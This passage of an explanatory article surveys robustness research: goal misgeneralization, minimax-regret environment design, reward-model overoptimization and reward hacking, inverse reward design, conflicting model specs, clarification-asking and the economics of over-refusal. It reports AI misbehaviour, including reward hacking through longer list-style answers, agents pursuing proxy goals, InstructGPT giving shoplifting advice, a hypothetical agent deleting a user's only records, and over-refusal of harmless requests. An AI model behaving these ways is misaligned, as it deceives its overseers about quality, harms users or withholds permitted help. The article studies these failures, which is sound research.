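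Adaptation of this kind suits changes in load or friction, because the robot met similar changes in training. It is less reliable for kinds of effect that were absent from training. Cha and colleagues gave all their humanoid policies a network that summarised recent history, but the ordinary randomized policies still fell on the mat. The robot also has to stay upright long enough to learn from what is happening.

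Researchers who have little faith in a simulator can still use it to test training methods. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) distinguishes a "digital twin", a near-exact copy that produces the final policy, from a rougher simulator used only for such tests. In the second case the final policy learns from real data, so errors in the simulator can mislead researchers about which method works best but don't directly affect the robot's behaviour.

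### When failures are affordable

The deploy-and-repair loop makes sense for the puck-pushing arm because a failed attempt lasts about eight seconds and breaks nothing. Grasping is similar. One system in He and Xu's survey succeeded in 70% of real grasps after simulated training, and in 91% after also practising on 5,000 real ones. The higher rate was comparable to that of a system trained on 580,000 real attempts, so simulation greatly reduced the number of failures but did not eliminate them.

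Testers may never see rare failures. If a robot completes ten trials without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without an accident, under conditions like those of real use. Each substantial repair also changes the policy, which weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

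The first example of a rare and serious failure is therefore likely to occur in ordinary use and harm someone. In such cases, a safety margin such as SPiDR's is worth the lost performance, as is a rule that makes the robot stop when its uncertainty is high, provided that stopping is safe. He and Xu take a similar view of worst-case training, which they find worthwhile when the conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but needlessly limiting to performance otherwise.

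Developers of AI agents can use the same loop, and repairs are quicker in software. But a faulty version may be running for thousands of customers before anyone reports a problem, whereas a laboratory usually tests one robot at a time. A limited release exposes fewer people to faults but, like a short series of robot trials, will probably miss rare failures.

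## Does varied training teach the intended goal?

The humanoid that fell on the gym mat had lost the ability to walk. A policy can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose. Suppose a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The goals "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then fit the training almost equally well. If someone later moves the cheese, a mouse that learned the second goal will skilfully navigate an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner.

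This failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, occurs when a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It can happen even if the reward is correct, as it is here, where the mouse earns points only for cheese. Randomizing the walls and the starting point makes the mouse a better navigator, but only moving the cheese separates the two goals.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

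*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one, the researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game with randomly generated levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

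*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed that this kind of failure can be worse than incompetence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and trained alongside a bot that did so. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than a policy acting at random, even though it could observe the penalties. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

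It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them with two different goals in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object was enough to predict which one an agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, so varied training at the end may not erase a goal learned earlier. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

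### When the wrong goal counts as nearly optimal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when training can leave in place a wrong goal, which they call a *proxy*. A situation is *proxy-distinguishing*, or "telling" for short, if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount C. In the other situations they consider, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there cannot discourage the proxy. The dangerous case is when α, the share of telling situations in training, is near 0 and β, their share in deployment, is near 1.

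Real training never finds the exact optimum. Suppose it can end with any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first theorem shows that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true score there by more than β·C. Training can end with this policy because it loses nothing in ordinary situations and at most 1 in each telling one, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within ε.

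For example, suppose a mouse scores 1 in a maze if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.995 in training, which counts as near-optimal when ε is 1%. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, the same mouse averages 0.10.

An exactly optimal policy would fetch the cheese in every maze, even if the mazes that distinguish the intended goal from other goals were rare. But when training is only approximate, all of the error can fall on those rare mazes. A complete failure there has a loss of only 1, not infinity as in the LQR problem, so a low average loss doesn't rule it out.

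The second theorem concerns minimax regret, the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese is reachable but not in the corner, so its largest regret is 1 however rare those mazes are. A mouse that can see the whole maze could achieve zero regret everywhere. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax optimum therefore loses at most 0.01 in any maze, so it scores within 0.01 of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that a policy that is near-optimal for every possible mix must be near-optimal for minimax regret.

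Using the same ε for both rules makes the comparison look fairer than it is. An average within 0.01 of the best still allows complete failure in 1% of mazes. Keeping the largest regret to 0.01 means avoiding complete failure in every maze, which is much harder. The theorem also assumes that training can find the worst mazes. If the search underestimates the largest regret by up to 0.05, the guaranteed limit on regret rises from 0.01 to 0.06.

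The guarantee weakens further when the policy can't see everything that matters. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse has time to open only one. No policy can keep its regret below 0.5 in both versions of such a maze. A policy could also lose 0.5 in ordinary, fully visible mazes and still be optimal for minimax regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training can stall because it keeps returning to situations like the two-door mazes, where regret can't fall any further. Their refined rule also requires good performance in the remaining situations, and their algorithm kept learning where the ordinary one stalled.

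### Why the worst score is a poor guide

A designer might instead try to maximise the policy's lowest score, but this fails if success is impossible in even one environment. If walls surround the cheese in one maze, every policy's lowest score is 0, so a mouse that always fetches reachable cheese ties with one that never moves. Every policy also has 0 regret in that maze, so the maze doesn't affect a choice based on regret. In robust control, the choice between cost and regret affected how cautious the controller was, but here it can determine whether the agent learns anything.

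*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives two small examples in which the rules pick different policies. In the first example, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-score rule picks the first policy because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret picks the second because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

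The other example has five environments, and a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 in every environment. Five others each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different environment. These five average 80, so maximizing the average score selects one of them despite its failure. Their largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the steady policy, so minimizing the largest regret (minimax regret) selects the policy that always succeeds.

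Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed the problem with hopeless environments by training mice on the lowest-scoring mazes. In most runs, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes the algorithm selected, compared with about 18% of random mazes. The resulting policies performed badly even when the cheese was in its usual corner.

### Searching for the mazes with the most regret

Dennis and colleagues introduced a way to train for minimax regret, called *regret-based environment design*. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, and three networks learn together:

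1. A builder sets the parameters to create a maze.
2. The agent that the designer wants to train attempts the maze, and so does a second agent.
3. The builder and the second agent earn the second agent's score minus the first agent's score, which serves as an estimate of regret. The first agent learns to make this difference smaller.

The builder gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because both agents fail. It gets the most reward for a maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet, so the mazes get harder as the first agent improves. On a hand-made labyrinth that none of the agents had trained on, agents trained this way succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for worst-score training and none for domain randomization. The goal was never ambiguous, so this result is about navigation skill.

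To test whether varied training teaches the intended goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods that select mazes instead of building them from scratch. *Robust prioritized level replay* (PLR⊥) draws mazes from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the regret of each, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimates and trains only on those. *ACCEL* also makes randomly edited copies of the stored mazes. In the main experiments, the edits never changed whether a maze was approximately telling, so ACCEL could multiply telling mazes it had already found but could not create the first one by editing.

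Both methods require the best achievable score in each maze. The researchers tried both an exact value, calculated by a program that solves the maze, and an estimate, the highest score the agent had achieved in that maze. Only the estimate would be available in most realistic tasks.

### Results in three small worlds

The experiments used three worlds, each a 13-by-13 grid. In the second, the proxy goal is to reach a dish that usually holds the cheese. In the third, the mouse earns points for opening chests, each opening uses up a key, and the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of telling mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the policies on telling mazes.

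| World | Ordinary mazes | Telling mazes | Share domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The regret-based methods often succeeded with far fewer telling mazes. With the cheese in the corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of mazes were telling, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds even at 0.001%, or one maze in 100,000. At the settings used in the two cheese worlds, ACCEL draws roughly 1.5 million new mazes in a run, so only about 16 would have been telling, but storing and copying those was enough to change what the mouse learned.

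More training helps domain randomization, as the first theorem suggests, because it reduces ε. In the dish world, domain randomization with 0.1% telling mazes gradually stopped failing when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares of telling mazes, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The thresholds also depend on how the researchers presented the world to the mouse. In the dish world, the input repeated the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When both appeared once, randomization was fairly robust even with few telling mazes. A developer therefore can't assume that 1% or 10% is a safe share for another task.

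Regret-based training didn't noticeably reduce performance in ordinary mazes. Its main drawback was the extra computation. A run in the cheese worlds took about 80 minutes instead of 40, because the methods have to try out mazes before choosing which to train on. Training only on mazes that distinguish the intended goal from other goals would have been a worse tradeoff, at least in the keys-and-chests world, where it reduced performance in ordinary mazes.

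### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The mazes that teach the most about the intended goal in that world contain few chests, so the mouse seldom gets a high score in them by luck. Suppose the mouse reliably opens one chest in a maze where it could open three, and has never opened more than one. Its true regret is about 2, but its estimated regret is 0. The algorithm then discards the maze and keeps others that teach less about the goal. ACCEL was more vulnerable to this than PLR⊥, apparently because editing mazes let the biased estimates have more influence on which mazes it used.

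This weakness matters beyond one toy world. The estimate is least reliable when the agent pursues the proxy so consistently that it never happens to find anything better, which is also when the designer most needs an accurate estimate.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* is one attempt, and *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the drawbacks of several existing methods. Training a new optimal policy for every candidate environment gives a direct estimate but requires a lot of computation when each policy takes long to train. Dennis and colleagues use a second agent, which requires less computation but may receive no useful learning signal, making the estimate poor.

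*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favours environments that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered, instead of estimating regret. This seems sensible for teaching skills but riskier for correcting goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so this rule would give that maze a low priority.

### Can the designer produce telling situations?

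The guarantee for minimax regret covers only situations that training can generate. In the main experiments, when the share of telling mazes was zero, the regret-based methods had none to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese, and ACCEL prevented the failure even when it started with no telling mazes. They didn't have to specify that the cheese's position mattered, but they needed a simulator that could change it.

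The telling situations don't have to cover everything the agent will meet. In another test, the cheese in the telling mazes appeared only in a limited region around the corner. The regret-based methods still sometimes produced mice that fetched it from anywhere in the maze, while domain randomization did poorly whatever the size of that region.

If no training situation distinguishes the intended goal from another goal, we can't tell from good training results which one the agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of this. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere, a training method that guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

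Designers can easily overlook a feature that never changes. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange someone's social life. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" would have led to the same behaviour, and few designers would have thought to simulate a pandemic. Better environment generators may help. *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to generate both the environments and the policies in a zero-sum game. A language model might generate a pandemic where an engineer would only vary the restaurants, but it is not guaranteed to generate the situation that matters.

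Another option is to keep several policies that fit the training equally well and ask a person whenever the policies disagree. Goel, Pei and Wang's stopping rule uses a similar comparison. Shah and colleagues warn that an agent may become too cautious if it acts only when all the policies agree.

### Is the reward right in those situations?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in telling situations, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If the reward is wrong there, minimax regret can do more harm than averaging, because a method that is good at finding rare, informative situations is also good at finding rare mistakes in the reward. Suppose that in one maze in 1,000, a software fault gives the mouse 1 point for touching a certain wall and nothing for the cheese. A mouse that ignores the fault loses 0.001 on average,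 so domain randomization does little to change its behavior. But its regret in that maze is 1, and regret-based training will keep presenting the maze until the mouse learns to touch the wall.

It can be hard to tell whether a reward based on human ratings was right. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have seen few harmful requests in training, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all its training data. If so, adding more harmful requests with correct ratings might have fixed the problem. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, adding more harmful requests rated the same way would have taught the model to give such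 advice more reliably.

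## What to do when the reward or the written rules are themselves uncertain

If OpenAI's raters really did prefer the harmful answer, the reward itself was wrong. A designer can apply the same three rules to uncertainty about what people want, but averaging does not by itself add caution in that case.

### Why averaging over goals adds no caution

Suppose the designer of the one-dimensional controller knows that a is 1.05 but not how much effort should count. The weight on u² is either 500 or 1,500, with equal probability. The variance v of the state is the same in both cases, so the average cost of a gain k is

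½(1 + 500k²)·v + ½(1 + 1500k²)·v = (1 + 1000k²)·v.

This is exactly the cost for a weight of 1,000, so the best gain is still −0.106. Suppose instead that the weight is 1,000 and a is either 1.00 or 1.10. The same gain costs about 61 when a is 1.00 and 1,009 when a is 1.10. The average is 535, nearly five times the cost of 112 at the mean value of a. Averaging over the dynamics strengthens the best gain to about −0.17, while averaging over the effort weights leaves it unchanged.

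*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) states that, in general, planning for the average over possible rewards is the same as planning with the mean reward. This matters, for example, when an agent asked to free up space finds a folder that has a 99% chance of being junk and a 1% chance of being the only copy of important records. Deleting the folder is worth 20 points if it is junk and −500 if it isn't. Compressing it saves less space but is worth 10 points either way. The agent could also ask first, which subtracts 1 point for the user's time.

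| Choice | Reward if junk | Reward if records | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 20 | −500 | 14.8 |
| Compress | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask, then do what is best | 19 | 9 | 18.9 |

An agent that can't ask and maximizes average reward chooses deletion. It weights the possible disaster only by its probability, so it would choose compression if the loss were 2,000 points. An agent that follows a worst-case rule chooses compression, which earns 10 points less than deletion in 99% of cases. Asking has the highest average reward and avoids the disaster. Replacing the two possible rewards with their mean would remove the reason to ask, so the equivalence fails for an agent that can learn before it acts.

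Running the system reveals less about goals than about dynamics. A controller with memory can work out the dynamics parameter *a* from successive states, but those states contain no information about how much weight to give effort, so people have to specify that.

When the uncertainty is about rewards, the worst-case rule's choice can depend on a constant that doesn't affect which action is better. For example, adding 1,000 points to both actions in the "records" case makes the lowest reward 20 for deletion and 10 for compression, so the rule switches to deletion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compare each reward with a reference point, such as the reward for staying put. Minimax regret also avoids the problem. The largest regret remains 510 for deletion and 10 for compression because the added constant cancels.

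### Optimising a single reward model too hard

Certainty equivalence worked well in the LQR problem because small errors in the estimate had little effect on the cost. A reward model's errors can do much more harm, because training searches for high-scoring answers, and some answers score highly only because of those errors. The result is *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

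Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far this moved the distribution of answers from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose square root is d below. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

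R(d) = d·(α − β·d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If quality and noise were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any rise in the score would be real improvement, so quality would keep rising. The errors must therefore be more harmful than noise of this kind. The usual penalty for straying from the starting model didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from that model. It worked like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

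Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well.

More data help surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

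σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When M limits the improvement, doubling the improvement requires quadrupling log M, so if 1,000 comparisons support a certain gain, twice that gain takes roughly 10¹². In LQR, by contrast, excess cost shrinks as 1/N, because every experiment adds information about the same few parameters. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, each answer has its own independent quality, so comparing some answers reveals nothing about the rest.

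The model may be too pessimistic because real answers resemble one another, but it fitted the experimental results well. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 noise-free comparisons, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow only as the logarithm of the amount of data.

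*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about limiting optimisation. It gives conditions under which almost any objective based on outcomes leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount, which the designer has to work out, avoids this and still produces valuable outcomes.

### Pessimism, and the errors that reward models share

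A designer can train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the common ways of combining their scores from one formula:

effective reward = −(1/t)·log(average of exp(−t·reward)).

This is the entropic risk from domain randomization, rewritten for rewards. Its two extremes are the mean and the lowest score. In the file example, deletion has an effective reward of 13.2 at t = 0.001, so the agent still deletes. At t = 0.01, the effective reward of deletion is −83, so the agent compresses instead.

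A common shortcut subtracts t/2 times the variance from the mean, which is exact for a normal distribution. For deletion at t = 0.01, it gives 1.4 instead of −83. Compression still scores best here, but the shortcut greatly understates the effect of a rare disaster. With only five reward models, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models, each a language model fine-tuned on preference data. They used the reward models to pick the best of several summaries of an online post, then measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one. This win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% when they also differed in pretraining. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble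 generally did worse than other ways of combining the scores, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

The ensembles didn't prevent every kind of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that exploits errors in the reward. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models rewarded these features, so disagreement between them didn't reveal the problem.

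*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if the judges were accurate and long answers really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as the result of a program that checks a mathematical answer, can distinguish the two cases.

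Shared errors also limit what a designer gains from extra judges. If J judges have equally variable errors with average correlation ρ (rho), they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

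A designer can instead penalise unfamiliar answers, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model scores reliably, so they subtract the prediction error from the answer's score. They trained the network on school mathematics questions (GSM8K) and tested the method on GSM8K and two less familiar sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the method picked from 512 candidates.

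| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty did not reduce ordinary performance in these tests. On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% at its best number of candidates, and adding the penalty raised that peak to 82.6%. On the two less familiar sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. That result probably depends on the task, because typical answers to a mathematics question are often right, but the same penalty could reject an unusually good essay. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for similarly rejecting good answers that are only slightly unusual, because it keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original one.

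### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the stated reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as the definition of the goal. In their method, *inverse reward design*, the robot interprets the reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. The method then works as follows:

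1. For each possible true reward, it calculates how well a robot that follows Alice's stated reward would do on her test maps.
2. It treats a possible reward as more likely if the stated reward produces good behaviour by that standard. How much more likely depends on how competent Alice is assumed to be.
3. It plans a route that does well even under the least favourable of the likely rewards.

No test map contained lava, so every possible penalty for lava fits the evidence equally well. The robot can't rule out a severe penalty, so it goes around the lava. Without the third step, it would use the mean lava penalty, and the uncertainty would have no effect.

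In simulation, robots using this method entered lava much less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. This held even when the robots had no lava sensor and received only raw measurements that differed between kinds of ground. The robots using this method did worse when they first sorted the ground into the three kinds Alice had thought of, because some lava then looked like a target.

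The main drawback is that the robot avoids anything new, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". The method also fails if the set of rewards it considers is itself misspecified, so that none is close to the true one. For example, if the robot described terrain only by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour, a weighted sum of the three probably couldn't express what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to making better use of the uncertainty.

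### Training for preferences that may be wrong

*Distributionally robust* preference training adds caution earlier, while the model learns from people's choices. It trains the model for the worst-case distribution of preferences within a set distance of the recorded one.

A simple version shows what this does. Suppose a share q of people prefer the first of two answers, and the model learns a margin m by which to favour it. The standard loss is

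log(1 + e^m) − q·m,

which is lowest at m = log(q/(1 − q)). This loss is linear in q, so averaging over possible values of q again gives the same result as using the mean. Robust training instead assumes that the true share may differ from the recorded one by up to, say, 0.1, and prepares for the worst value. It treats a 90% preference as 80%, which cuts the margin from 2.2 to 1.4. It ignores a 55% preference completely, because the true majority might favour the other answer.

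*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes training robust only to uncertainty about preferences. It argues that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers but is unlikely to settle what people prefer. People may also want different things. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related method that divides the preference data into groups and trains for the least favourable weighting of those groups.

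These methods handle modest noise better than systematic mistakes. If 90% of raters chose a harmful answer that only 10% should have chosen, the uncertainty set would have to allow an error of 0.8, which is wide enough to erase every preference in the data. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) also lists added conservatism and extra computation as common limitations of earlier robust methods.

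### When written rules conflict

Written specifications can reduce uncertainty about goals, but people and models still have to interpret them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, annotators and training algorithms have wide discretion over which answer to rank higher. Ambiguity in the specification then adds noise to the reward.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* tested twelve models on generated requests that set two reasonable values against each other, such as doing exactly what a user asks and giving sound business advice. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The researchers meant the requests to be hard, so these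 figures don't show how often models diverge on ordinary ones.

*Stress-Testing* then used three language models to judge whether five OpenAI models had followed the company's published Model Spec. By the judges' majority vote, all five models failed or were borderline in 0.7% of the scenarios where the five disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In some of these cases, every possible answer broke some rule. For example, the models were supposed to "assume best intentions", but safety rules pointed towards refusing a request that might be for legitimate research.

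The judges disagreed too. They gave the same verdict in about 70% of cases, with moderate agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). One request was for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while another rejected it because leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate.

A majority vote roughly corresponds to averaging over readings of the rules. The worst-case rule would accept an answer only if every judge did. By that standard, all five models failed in 49.4% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, five times as many as by majority vote. Much of the difference may come from mistakes by individual judges, but it shows how hard it is to satisfy every reading at once, which is impossible where the rules truly contradict each other.

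Disagreement between models is also an incomplete test of a specification. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec required them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Since they agreed, a search for disagreement would have missed this conflict with the spec, much as an ensemble misses an error that all its members share.

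Under the 2025 Model Spec that the researchers tested, a model facing unclear intent should assume good intentions and follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. It could push back politely if a request seemed to go against the user's own interests. A separate section, "stay in bounds", set firm limits. This combination resembles the LQR compromise of optimising for the best estimate while excluding disasters. The researchers found that it broke down when a request carried a risk that the limits didn't list, leaving the model to decide whether the charitable reading or the safety rule should take priority.

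### Asking before acting

In the file example, asking could raise the average reward by up to 5.1 points, from 14.8 for an agent that simply deletes to 19.9 for one that is perfectly informed. If the agent were already certain the folder was junk, asking would add nothing. A good agent therefore has to recognise when the possible goals call for different actions and a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

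Current agents differ widely in how they use the chance to ask users for clarification, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). The paper reviews tests like *LHAW* (2026), which removed information from long tasks and gave agents a tool for asking the user. Across the studies it covers, vague instructions made agents perform worse, and asking recovered part of the loss.

Training can improve an agent's decision about whether to ask for missing details. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to do this. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear combined. Other methods asked about as often but were much less accurate about when a question was necessary. The trained agent still went ahead without asking on about one in seven vague instructions, a rate that may be acceptable for formatting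 a document but is far too high for deleting the only copy of someone's records.

How developers score an agent also affects whether it learns to ask for clarification. If they count only finished tasks, a lucky guess scores higher than a sensible question that leaves the task waiting for an answer. *AM-Bench* (2026) accepts that waiting for a necessary answer can be appropriate, and it records requests for clarification separately from task completion. Other tests penalise both unnecessary questions and failures to ask.

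An agent probably can't settle every question at the start. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. The user's time is limited, so an agent that asks too many trivial questions may not get careful answers to the important ones.

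## Is over-refusal the price of caution?

When an instruction is vague, an agent can ask the user what they want. Asking helps much less when the agent is unsure whether the user means harm, because a malicious user can lie. The agent then has to help or refuse, and it will sometimes refuse harmless requests. How often it does so depends on how cautious its designers are and how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

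### The decision to help or refuse

Suppose a request is harmful with probability p. Helping is worth b if the request is benign and costs L if it is harmful, while refusing is worth 0. On average, helping is worth

(1 − p)·b − p·L,

which is negative when p is greater than b/(b + L). If b is 1 and L is 99, a model that maximizes average value should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1%.

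The worst-case rule ignores p. Helping could cause a loss of L and refusing never causes any loss, so the model refuses every request that has any chance of being harmful.

Minimax regret also does not use p, but it includes the benefit lost when the model refuses a benign request. That refusal has a regret of b, and helping with a harmful request has a regret of L. If the model refuses with probability q, the two regrets are q·b and (1 − q)·L. The maximum regret is lowest when the two are equal, at q = L/(L + b), which is 99% in the example. A model that is not allowed to randomize refuses whenever L is greater than b.

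Randomizing would be a poor policy in practice. It lowers the largest regret only from 1 to 0.99, and a user who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting an answer within 69 attempts.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Neither cautious rule accounts for how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 blocked requests is harmful.

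Blocking every flagged request can still be the right choice. It prevents 99 harmful answers and loses 9,999 useful ones, which is worthwhile if L is more than 101 times b. Without the detector, the designer's only cautious option would be to refuse everything, which is worthwhile only if L is more than 9,999 times b. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a detector is too cautious.

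The designer could catch more harmful requests by lowering the detector's threshold or by building a better detector. Suppose the detector gives each request a risk score, and the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width. If it catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, the centres of the curves are about 4.65 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold to catch 99.9% raises false alarms from 1% to 5.9%. A better detector, with the centres about 5.42 standard deviations apart, would catch 99.9% with only 1% false alarms.

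Over-refusal can come from a cautious threshold or from a model's poor ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A cautious threshold prevents some harm, and the designer has to judge whether that justifies the extra refusals. If the problem is poor discrimination, a better model could refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more harmful ones.

### What the benchmarks and a large audit found

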